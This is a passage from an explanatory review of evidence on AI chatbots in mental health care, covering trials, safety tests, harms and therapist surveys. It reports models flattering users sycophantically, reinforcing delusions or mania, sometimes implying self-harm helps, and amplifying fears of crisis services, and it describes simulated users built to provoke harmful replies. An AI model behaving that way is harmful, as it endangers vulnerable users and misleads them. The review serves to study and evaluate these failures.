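Kai users' anxiety scores improved by only 0.9 points. The other 1.2 points of the gap between the two groups came from the therapy group getting worse, by as much as the students on the waitlist. In this trial, then, Kai outperformed a group therapy that had no measurable effect on anxiety. Among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 52 of 92 Kai users had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy.

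It isn't clear why the group therapy failed. Attendance was good, averaging 10.3 of the 12 sessions. But each group had about 20 members, so each person could talk for at most four and a half minutes on average in a 90-minute session. Kai users spent an average of 82 minutes a week on their own concerns, whenever they liked. In HCPLive's interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani said that the trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough. Shoshani also declined to call AI "better than therapy".

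The group therapy helped a little with depression. Students who had it finished 1.25 points better on the PHQ-9 than those on the waitlist. Kai users finished another 0.65 points better, but that difference did not meet the stricter threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set because they were measuring several outcomes.

Licensed clinicians also reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as suggesting a crisis, and they could contact the student. A human support team is available around the clock, according to a press release on EurekAlert!, whereas ChatGPT users have no such team.

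There are other reasons for caution. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the product. The team registered the trial on May 12, 2025, about a month after the start dates in both papers. The registration lists substance use as a main outcome, but neither paper does. About 35% of each group did not complete the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

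*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that users of the chatbot Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Unlike the surveys of ChatGPT users, this finding comes from a trial that assigned the chatbot at random. But it concerns intentions rather than canceled appointments, and some students may have lost interest in therapy because they felt better.

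The same registration describes a second experiment that would be more useful, comparing Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counseling service and with a waitlist. No result appears to have been published. The plan called for only 164 students across the three groups, about 55 in each, which is too few to show that Kai and a counselor are equally good.

### AI feedback in an online course

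A Swedish trial compared AI with human therapists at one small part of a therapist's job, writing comments on patients' exercises. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave adults with social anxiety disorder a nine-week online course based on a self-help book. In courses like this, a therapist usually spends about 20 minutes a week writing comments for each patient. OpenAI models wrote the comments for half of the people who got them, and a psychologist read every AI message before sending it but never changed one. Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final semester, wrote the comments for the other half.

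Of the participants who got feedback, the researchers also lied to half about whether a person or an AI had written it. Before the trial, 74% of people had rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback. But neither the actual author nor the one participants were told about made a detectable difference to how much they improved.

On a 0-to-68 social anxiety scale, people with AI feedback finished an estimated 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback. The plausible range was from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped early with 263, and barely half of those who got feedback completed the final questionnaire.

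People who took the course, in any version, finished far less anxious than people on the waitlist (*d* = 1.23). Those who took it without feedback did about as well as those who got some, so perhaps it made little difference who wrote the comments because the comments themselves had little effect. The trial had too few people to be sure of that either, and only 20 of the 44 in the no-feedback group answered at the end.

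### A nurse hotline and other comparisons

In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (2025), Chen, Lam and colleagues assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to contact either a chatbot or a nurse during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had built the chatbot to answer health questions, including some about vaccination. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the two were comparable.

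This study is poor evidence about treatment. Most of the parents had few symptoms at the start. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the study, compared with 41 of 62 in the hotline group. Participants filled in the second questionnaire right after their conversation, or when reminded. Since the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, one conversation can hardly have changed the true answers, although it may have changed people's mood as they answered.

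In an older trial, the therapy chatbot Woebot did no worse than a clinician-led group at reducing depression over four weeks, according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. The review found no effect size or significance test reported for that result, so it is hard to interpret.

AI may also let each professional treat more people. Palmer (2026) reports that a program combining AI with human support got results comparable to human-delivered care with an average of 1.6 hours of clinician time per participant, up to eight times less than usual. If this finding holds up, such programs could make professional care much cheaper. But the finding doesn't show that the AI would do as well without the clinicians.

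### When does "no difference" mean "as good as"?

Several of these trials found no significant difference between the chatbot and the human help, but in a small trial that doesn't show the two work equally well. Suppose 20 people use a chatbot, 20 see a therapist, and both groups finish with the same average PHQ-9 score. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 5, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as about 3.2 points in favor of either one.

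A difference of 3.2 points is most of the benefit that therapy usually brings. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions*, pooled 409 trials of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, given individually, in groups and in other formats. They found an average effect of 0.79 against control groups, such as waitlists and usual care. With a standard deviation of 5, that is about 4 points on the PHQ-9. The imaginary trial of 40 people could therefore find "no difference" even if the chatbot delivered only a fifth of the benefit of therapy.

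Therabot's effect of about 0.85 against a waitlist and ChatGPT's 0.44 are not directly comparable with the 0.79 benchmark, because they come from different patients, different control groups and much shorter treatments. Kabrel argues that similar effect sizes in separate trials do not make two treatments interchangeable. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to one treatment or the other can compare them fairly.

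The right design for that is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The chatbot passes only if the whole plausible range lies below the margin:

upper end of the range for (chatbot score − therapist score) < margin

Hlynsson and colleagues set their margin for social anxiety at 0.30 standard deviations. They did not set one for depression, but the same rule gives an example for the PHQ-9, where their participants had a standard deviation of 5.1:

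margin = 0.30 × 5.1 = 1.53 points

After the course, people with AI feedback scored an estimated 0.49 points worse on the PHQ-9 than people with human feedback, with a range from 0.99 better to 1.97 worse. The AI feedback fails the test because that range extends past the 1.53-point margin. The trial can't rule out a shortfall bigger than the margin, but it doesn't show that the AI feedback was worse. The AI feedback also failed the researchers' own test on social anxiety, where the range reached 5.9 points worse and the margin was 3.3.

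The same margin can be applied to the other trials that report PHQ-9 scores. A minus sign means that the chatbot did better.

| Comparison | Difference | Plausible range | Below 1.53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human feedback (Hlynsson and colleagues) | 0.49 | −0.99 to 1.97 | No |
| Chatbot or nurse hotline (Chen and colleagues) | −0.90 | −2.2 to 0.4 | Yes |
| Kai or group therapy (Shoshani and colleagues) | −0.65 | −1.30 to −0.01 | Yes |

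(The range for the hotline trial is calculated from the published standard error.)

The hotline trial met the standard for showing that the chatbot was no worse than the nurses, but this result means little because depression did not fall significantly among the people who called the nurses. A chatbot that is no worse than an ineffective treatment may be ineffective too. A non-inferiority trial therefore needs a comparison treatment that clearly works, and ideally a third group that gets no treatment, to prove it.

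The Kai trial had such a group, and its result for depression is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can match care led by a professional. But the group therapy's advantage over the waitlist was only 1.25 points, less than a third of the 4-point benchmark. That was also less than the margin of 1.53, so a chatbot that did nothing could have passed in a big enough trial. Kai did better than that, since its whole range lies below zero. It was at least as good as this group therapy for depression, but a typical course of individual therapy would be much harder to match.

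The choice of margin matters even when a chatbot is compared with effective therapy. The chatbot could be called "non-inferior" despite a shortfall of 1.53 points, which is 38% of the 4-point benchmark for what therapy achieves. Accepting that loss might make sense for a health service with a long waiting list, but not for the teacher who can see her therapist for $25.

If ChatGPT and a therapist were equal, a trial would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing it with this margin. The researchers would also have to recruit people willing to accept either treatment and pay for perhaps 2,000 hours of therapy. The Kai trial was big enough, so a trial of this size is feasible.

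### Why people can prefer a chatbot's reply

Chatbots do much better in studies that ask people to rate written replies. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared therapists' answers to real patient questions with answers from three general chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The 150 users and 23 licensed therapists in the study rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet both groups said they would still rather get support from a human therapist.

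Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from style, since their answers were longer, easier to read and more positive in tone. The test also leaves out much of what therapists are trained to do. A therapist answering a stranger's question in writing can't ask questions, wait, or come back to the subject the next week.

Hlynsson and colleagues cite research in which people rated human replies higher once they knew a human had written them, while ratings of AI replies hardly changed.

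A rating measures how a reply seems to the reader, while a treatment outcome is a change in the patient weeks or months later. A highly rated reply can lead to a worse outcome. For example, a man with social anxiety might ask whether he can skip a colleague's party. The kindest-sounding answer may be that he should look after himself and stay home. A cognitive behavioral therapist would probably encourage him to go for half an hour and see whether the disaster he fears happens. He might rate that answer lower, but avoiding parties is part of what keeps his anxiety going.

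In two of the trials in this section, participants' experience of treatment did not match its results. In the Israeli trial, 91% of people in group therapy said the sessions were helpful, although their anxiety had risen as much as that of people on the waitlist. In the Swedish trial, 47% of the participants who were asked about negative effects reported more anxiety, even though the course led to large improvements. Treatment for anxiety often involves facing the things one fears, so some discomfort during treatment is normal.

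Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *TherapyGym* that preference ratings miss the clinically critical parts of therapy. Their automated test scores whole conversations on how well a chatbot applies the techniques of cognitive behavioral therapy, using a scale designed for human therapists, and checks separately for safety. They tried the scoring system on 133 real counseling sessions led by clinicians, and it clearly separated the good sessions from the bad ones. This is a better guide than asking which reply raters prefer, but it measures the quality of the therapy, not whether anyone recovers.

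Trials that measure recovery are still rare. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of chatbots built on language models had been rigorously tested for whether they improve patients' health.

### What a therapist does besides lowering symptom scores

Symptom questionnaires capture only part of a professional's work. Three people might each score 14 on the PHQ-9, one because of grief, one because of an underactive thyroid and one because of bipolar disorder. The grieving person may need time and company, the person with the thyroid problem a blood test and hormone tablets, and the person with bipolar disorder a drug that steadies mood, since an antidepressant alone can set off a manic episode. A clinician's first job is to work out which cause applies. ChatGPT can suggest all three if the user describes the right symptoms, but it can't examine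 anyone, order the blood test or prescribe the drug.

A professional also judges how likely a person is to come to harm by asking about plans for suicide, earlier attempts and access to weapons or pills. If the risk is high, the professional can call a crisis team or arrange a hospital bed. Many therapists cannot prescribe medication, but they can refer a patient to a psychiatrist, a family doctor or a specialist in eating disorders, and explain the case so the patient doesn't have to explain it all again.

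A therapist who sees a client every week can notice signs that the client is getting worse, such as losing weight, no longer washing or missing two sessions in a row, and can phone to ask why. If someone stops typing to a general assistant, the assistant receives no information about whether they have recovered, lost interest or become too ill to get out of bed.

In most of these trials, people also did some of this work for the chatbot groups. In China, licensed psychotherapists interviewed everyone about depression and suicide risk before the trial began, and the research team monitored the chats. In Hong Kong, the team phoned people whose scores were worrying. Clinicians were also involved with Kai, and the Swedish psychologist read every message. These trials therefore compared two ways of delivering the conversation under professional supervision, which someone using ChatGPT at home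 does not have.

Professional care also fails some patients. Hlynsson and colleagues note that up to 40% of people with social anxiety disorder do not recover fully even after the best available treatment, and many people never receive that treatment. Language models can do some clinical tasks well. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a test in which a model with access to treatment guidelines chose the next treatment for bipolar depression about as well as experts, and made poor choices less often than ordinary clinicians. But the review adds that models have shown substantial gaps in consistency and safety when a case requires follow-up over several exchanges, as most psychiatric care does.

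Kabrel would ask for still more before calling the two kinds of therapy equivalent. Good therapists work through disagreements with their clients, which may teach people who find all relationships difficult how to repair one. Therapy can also help people form closer friendships or come to terms with the past, and its benefits can last for years, whereas most chatbot trials have followed people for only six to eight weeks. Kabrel admits that human therapy doesn't always achieve these things either. They seem a lot to demand of a chatbot that someone uses to get through exam season, but much more reasonable to demand of one meant to replace a therapist for a person with a long history of trauma.

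A missed diagnosis would hardly show up in average scores. If one chatbot user in 100 has bipolar disorder that a clinician would have caught, and missing it raises that person's depression score on the PHQ-9 by 10 points, the average for all 100 users rises by only 0.1 points.

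## What harm can come from relying on a general assistant?

A general assistant can respond badly to someone who is suicidal, agree with beliefs that are making a person ill, make a person dependent on it, or keep someone from getting proper care. In tests, recent models still sometimes respond badly to suicidal users and agree too readily with what users say. There is less evidence on dependence and delayed care, and nobody knows how often any of these harms leaves people worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

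Much of the literature discusses harms that might occur. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles. Of these, 32 were general discussions with no new data, 36 dealt with dependence, and only 7 dealt with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions (fixed false beliefs).

### What patients say about using a chatbot in a crisis

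Many patients turn to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and most of them do not find it helpful. At the outpatient clinic in Essen, Diel and colleagues asked the 245 patients who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health whether they had ever used one in a crisis. Of the 197 who answered, 121 (61%) had, and 82 of those 121 (68%) found it unhelpful. Even if none of the 48 who skipped the question had used one in a crisis, 49% of the 245 patients would have.

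Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so some may have meant a bad argument. But of the 100 patients who described their use in their own words, 17 mentioned acute distress or suicidal thoughts, and one had talked to a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to".

Daily users were more likely to have used a chatbot in a crisis (22 of 26) than people who had used one only once in the past three months (24 of 64). They were also somewhat more likely to say it had helped, though people it didn't help had presumably stopped using it.

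A chatbot that suggests calling a helpline may disappoint the user without harming them, and may be doing what a clinician would want. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with users who felt rejected by such safety messages when they were at their lowest. One user began to hold back what they told the chatbot, which makes it harder for the chatbot to respond well.

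A reply can also feel helpful but be unsafe, for instance if it calms someone for an hour when they need to be in a hospital. The Essen answers therefore measure disappointment better than harm. The question also covered use at any time, so some patients may have been describing models that are now years out of date.

Purohit and Heuer interviewed people in the UK with diagnosed conditions, who similarly thought chatbots were useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

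### How models do in safety tests

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without putting anyone at risk by having another AI model play a person in distress. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 such conversations with nine models, the newest from 2025. Each simulated user had one of five problems (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a fear of abandonment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or help with a risky plan. Each was told to draw out a bad reply, and the conversation ended when it succeeded or after ten exchanges.

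A separate model scored the replies from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

Claude models had played the users and scored the replies, which could have favored Claude. But when GPT-5 did both jobs, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still better than any rival had. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated about as well with the automated scores (0.49) as with one another's (0.41). This is reassuring about the scoring, but it also shows how much experts differ over what counts as a bad reply.

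The makers run their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives test results for an October 2025 update to GPT-5, based on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. In 2026, OpenAI published similar scores for GPT-Live-1, a model that talks with users aloud.

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | Older voice model | GPT-Live-1, 2026 |
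|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77 | 91 | 72 | 98 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27 | 92 | 57 | 84 |
| Emotional reliance | 50 | 97 | 72 | 91 |

(Scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The written and spoken tests used different prompts, so their scores are not comparable with each other.)

These are large improvements, but the scores measure how well the replies follow OpenAI's own rules. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge individual replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The failure rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI built the 2025 tests around cases its models were not yet handling well. OpenAI reports that its more recent GPT-6 Astra replies more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including ones where the danger comes from the context and not from the explicit request.

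In Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models, long conversations were harder to handle than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly signaled a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 78% of the longer conversations, even though it did almost perfectly in the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, so a good score on one safety test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

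Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, responded appropriately to 99.3% of risky single messages and in 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm (give or take 14 points). The second figure rose to 94% (give or take 7) with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation in its Claude app. Because Anthropic regularly updates its tests, the difference between 86% in 2025 and 60% in 2026 doesn't show that the models got worse. But Anthropic acknowledged some regressions on suicide and self-harm in the earlier Fable 5, which it says it largely dealt with by changing the instructions.

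Other companies that build apps on the same models have to write their own instructions, so a user of one of these apps could be talking to Fable 5.1 without the text that raised its score to 94%. The scores also don't measure the effect of a separate program in the Claude app, which scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines.

Anthropic's staff also read the conversations and found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5, an earlier model, to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, as a clinician would. But Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Anthropic changed the instructions before launch and says this partly fixed the problem.

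### Agreement that reinforces harmful beliefs

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Vecchione and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it validated them too much. The company later admitted it had not treated the problem as a reason to hold back the release.

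A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when it reinforces a user's illness. Suppose a man has slept three hours a night for a week, feels wonderful and wants to put his savings into a business he thought of a few days ago. He may be manic, and encouragement that might help a cautious person could lead him to lose his savings. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models did worst with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and that the models' replies became more concerning as conversations went on.

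The same study gives less support to the worry that chatbots harm people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by reassuring them. Models did best with simulated users who had the disorder and with those who were mainly looking for reassurance. But ten exchanges may be too few to reveal this harm, since one comforting answer about a locked door does little damage but fifty a day could keep the disorder going.

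A few of the Essen patients with eating disorders said they had used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss, including one with bulimia who was still doing so. Other patients asked about physical symptoms, such as whether a swollen lymph node might be cancer. One patient had noticed that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

Chatbots have trouble correcting a conversation that has already gone wrong. Anthropic had its late-2025 models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users. In conversations that started from scratch, all the newer models were much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 and much less likely to encourage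 delusions. Users may therefore be safer starting a new chat than continuing one that has been going wrong for weeks, though nobody seems to have tested this with patients.

The most alarming reports concern psychosis. Kahlon and colleagues describe a 2026 review that gathered 26 apparent cases of psychosis among people who used chatbots heavily, along with two cases of depression and suicide. One proposed explanation is that the chatbot adopts the user's language, agrees with a strange idea and adds detail to it, which the user takes as confirmation. This is plausible and fits the test results. But someone who is becoming manic or psychotic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because they are ill. It is unclear whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone who was not already vulnerable to it.

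### Growing dependence

The best close-up evidence on dependence comes from a six-month study by Vecchione and colleagues, who followed 18 American users through interviews, diaries and group discussions. One user did not notice how much the chatbot had come to matter until they asked themselves, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" People who noticed a problem rarely stopped. Several worried about dependence, one-sided validation or privacy but kept using the chatbot because their other options were worse, more expensive or unavailable.

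It's hard to say when relying on a chatbot becomes harmful. A lonely remote worker who talks to Claude every afternoon may be coping sensibly with a bad situation. It looks more like dependence if they start turning down invitations or can't make decisions without it. One of the Essen patients used a chatbot "really way too much" and described giving in more and more. The maker can also change the chatbot's personality overnight, a risk people don't run with a friend. Vecchione and colleagues note that model updates can disrupt relationships that users have come to rely on.

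Surveys link heavy or problematic use of chatbots to poorer mental health, but they rarely show which came first. Kahlon and colleagues cite a survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of moderate depression, but this may be because depressed people use AI more. The year-long study of loneliness described earlier suggests that chatbot use and loneliness affect each other.

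The two-week break from ChatGPT described earlier did not lower participants' average mood, but the most dependent users probably did not sign up for it.

### Delay in reaching proper care

Delaying treatment could do more damage than any single bad reply, because some conditions get worse without it. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might spend eight months discussing her mood swings with Gemini before seeing a doctor who could diagnose her. The evidence on delay is also weaker than for the other harms, and no study appears to have measured how often people who use general assistants put off care in this way.

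Surveys of people in treatment cannot show whether chatbots keep others from seeking it. Everyone in the Essen study had reached a clinic, so the study missed anyone whom a chatbot had persuaded to stay away. A few of the patients said that a chatbot had pointed them toward help, and one of them wrote that it had recommended seeing an experienced physician.

In the more recent American youth survey, chatbot users were more likely than other young people to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor. This is somewhat reassuring, but young people with worse symptoms are probably more likely to do both, and the survey can't show whether chatbot use delayed those discussions.

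A chatbot could delay people from seeking help by reinforcing their fears about it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated such fears and mildly amplified users' bad experiences with crisis services. These replies also directed the user to human support, but someone already afraid of calling may remember only the part that agreed with them.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI is the main source for how often people in serious distress use a general assistant. In October 2025, it estimated the share of ChatGPT's users who showed certain warning signs in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society reported at the time that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into people:

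800,000,000 × 0.15% = 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people presumably return each week.

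The true numbers could be quite different, because OpenAI finds these conversations with software that makes mistakes. When a problem is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide in a given week, and the software caught 90% of them, or 360,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, that would add about 800,000 people. The total would be about 1.16 million, close to OpenAI's estimate, but fewer than a third of those people would be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives. The software will also miss people who never put their intentions into words.

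### Why these figures cannot show how often chatbots cause harm

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that even a perfect count of suicidal users would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because people in distress look for someone to talk to and hundreds of millions of people have ChatGPT on their phones. It adds that even psychiatrists who know the patient find suicide hard to explain. It describes a woman whose attempt was so sudden that she could truthfully have told her psychiatrist at their last session that she wasn't considering suicide.

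Transcripts of harmful conversations can't show whether a chatbot prevents more suicide attempts than it causes, because there is no comparison group of similar people in similar distress who had no chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 people in some large group would attempt suicide in a given month without a chatbot. If a chatbot talked 100 of them out of it and pushed 50 people who wouldn't otherwise have attempted suicide into doing so, there would be 950 attempts and 50 disturbing transcripts. Journalists and courts would see the transcripts, but nobody would ever hear of most of the 100 people the chatbot had helped. If the numbers were reversed, there would be 1,050 attempts and 100 transcripts. An outsider couldn't tell from the transcripts whether the chatbot had reduced or increased the number of attempts without knowing how many to expect.

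The 26 cases of psychosis have the same limitation. They are the ones a clinician or reporter happened to notice and report, and we don't know how many other cases there were or how many vulnerable people use chatbots. The same goes for the deaths over which families have sued. Case reports still show how a chatbot can fail. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a delusion is evidence of a dangerous fault, whether or not the encouragement caused what happened next, and the maker can fix that fault without waiting for statistics.

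Clinical trials do have comparison groups, but they are far too small to detect rare harm. If nobody in a trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

3 ÷ number of participants

A trial that gave ChatGPT to 60 people and found no serious harm could not rule out a serious harm rate of 5%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people, and at that rate a service with 800 million users could seriously harm 80,000 of them. Many trials have not monitored harm at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes a review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to do so.

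The makers are better able to measure the harm. A company could give a safety update to a random half of its users before the others, then compare how often people in each half later show signs of crisis. This would show how much harm the update prevented, but not how much the chatbot causes overall.

### Professional therapy also harms some patients

Therapy can also do harm, as defenders of chatbots can fairly point out. In *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (2016), Crawford, Thana and colleagues surveyed 14,587 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales. About 5.2% reported lasting bad effects. The same rate among users of general assistants would be a scandal, but it would not make the assistants more harmful than the treatment their critics recommend.

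The figure has the same weakness as the chatbot figures. Patients judged for themselves whether treatment had harmed them, and some of those who got worse might have done so without it. There is also no comparable survey of people who use general assistants for mental health, so nobody can say whether treatment or a general assistant has the higher rate of harm.

The type of harm may differ too. A therapist who misjudges a patient affects one person, and a supervisor or colleague may notice. A faulty chatbot update can reach millions of people in the same week, although the maker can also correct it for all of them at once. For someone with no access to a therapist, the harm from a chatbot is better compared with the harm of having no help than with the 5.2%.

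### Is a specialized chatbot safer?

In the title of a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*, Nelson, Kalinich and Torous reject framing safety as a choice between therapy chatbots and general assistants. The article cites the trial of ChatGPT and ChatMind by Kuta and colleagues.

The test results give good reasons to agree with them. All nine models that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were general-purpose, but their results ranged from almost perfect to broadly concerning. Fable 5.1 went from 60% to 94% in long conversations when only its instructions changed. People can tell little about a product's model or instructions from whether it is sold for therapy, and a company could put a therapy label on a poorly tested app built on the weakest of the nine.

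The best argument for specialized chatbots is that some of them are supervised. The two Swedish therapy chatbots ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the general models in the safety test, but a second program checked every reply before the patient saw it, and users could ask for a psychologist to review one. Clinicians could contact students whose messages to Kai suggested a crisis. A general assistant could have safeguards like these, and a therapy chatbot could lack them, so it is more useful to ask what happens when a particular product's user is in danger, including at night, than whether the product is specialized.

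## What is happening to therapists and mental health services?

Most therapists now have clients who discuss their mental health with a chatbot, and many of those clients don't mention it in their sessions. It is much less clear whether chatbots have changed the demand for therapists or the length of waiting lists. Surveys of clinicians mostly record impressions, and most claims about jobs and services are forecasts.

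### What clinicians see

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% said their patients were using AI. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional.

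In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026), a lower share of respondents, 44.6% of 990, had clients who used generative AI for their mental health.

It's Complicated, a Berlin-based platform that connects clients with therapists, surveyed 324 clients and 300 therapists across Europe in 2026. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 72% of the therapists had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. That rise could easily be chance, because the earlier survey covered only 80 therapists (It's Complicated, *It's Complicated AI Report 2025*, 2025). The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 19. The two groups may also differ, because the platform set out to recruit more people from outside its own community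 in 2026 (It's Complicated, 2026).

Figures like 72% are easy to misread as a share of clients. A therapist with a full caseload needs only one talkative client to count:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − share of clients who mention it)^(number of clients)

If a therapist has 20 clients and each has a 6% chance of mentioning AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. The European figure is therefore consistent with only about one client in 17 bringing the subject up.

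Far more than 6% of clients probably use chatbots this way. At the German clinic described earlier, about 30% of patients had consulted one about their mental health. At that rate, a therapist with 20 clients would have about six who had done so, and less than a one in a thousand chance of having none. Yet more than half of the Swedish respondents reported no such clients. Some were students, who may have had few clients or none, but many of the others probably have clients who use a chatbot without telling them.

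The most quoted British figure is harder to interpret. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counselors and psychotherapists, who had seen "a 49% rise" over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. The figure could mean that a typical practitioner went from four such clients to six, or that 49% of practitioners noticed an increase of any size. Clients may also have become more willing to mention their AI use. Without the exact wording of the question, the figure is poor evidence of how fast use is growing.

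### What clinicians think of it

Most British practitioners are worried. In the same poll, 80% were concerned that clients were becoming too reliant on AI, and 76% said it was negatively affecting clients' wellbeing. In a survey by BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, 28% of therapists had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT.

Of American psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% of psychologists reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. That 15% is a share of psychologists, each of whom may have had only one such patient.

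These surveys probably overstate how strongly the average clinician feels. The American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and reports a completion rate of 6.3%. People with firm views on chatbots are more likely to answer a survey about them. Therapists also have a financial interest in the answer. Balick, a psychotherapist, admits that some of the profession's nervousness is about its own future.

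### Do clients tell their therapists?

Many clients who use AI don't tell their therapist, but the best-known recent figure for how many is unreliable. The headline of Balick's article says that six in ten of the European clients who use AI have not told their therapist, while the text says that only six in ten have, which would leave about 40% who haven't.

Other studies suggest that people often keep their chatbot use to themselves. Most of the Belgian students who had been in therapy had not told their therapist. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young American users had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. So at most about one in six had told a doctor, although many presumably were not seeing one about their mental health.

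Users who had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months did not seem more likely than other users to have told anyone about the chatbot (odds ratio 1.01). The analysis included only 184 users, so this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 2.35.

Some patients don't tell their therapists that they use AI because they are ashamed. More often, according to Sentio, they don't realize it is worth mentioning. Someone who also asks ChatGPT for recipes may not think to report it, just as they wouldn't report a web search. But some patients may be telling the chatbot things they would rather not tell a person. In the European survey, 47% of those who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder.

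Therapists can ask clients whether they use chatbots. According to Sentio, the American Psychological Association advises putting the question on intake forms and asking what has helped before asking what has gone wrong. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America suggests asking whether the chatbot is replacing something, such as group therapy or time with other people. Kahlon and colleagues point out that this sort of assessment rests on expert opinion, and that nobody has yet shown that it improves patients' outcomes.

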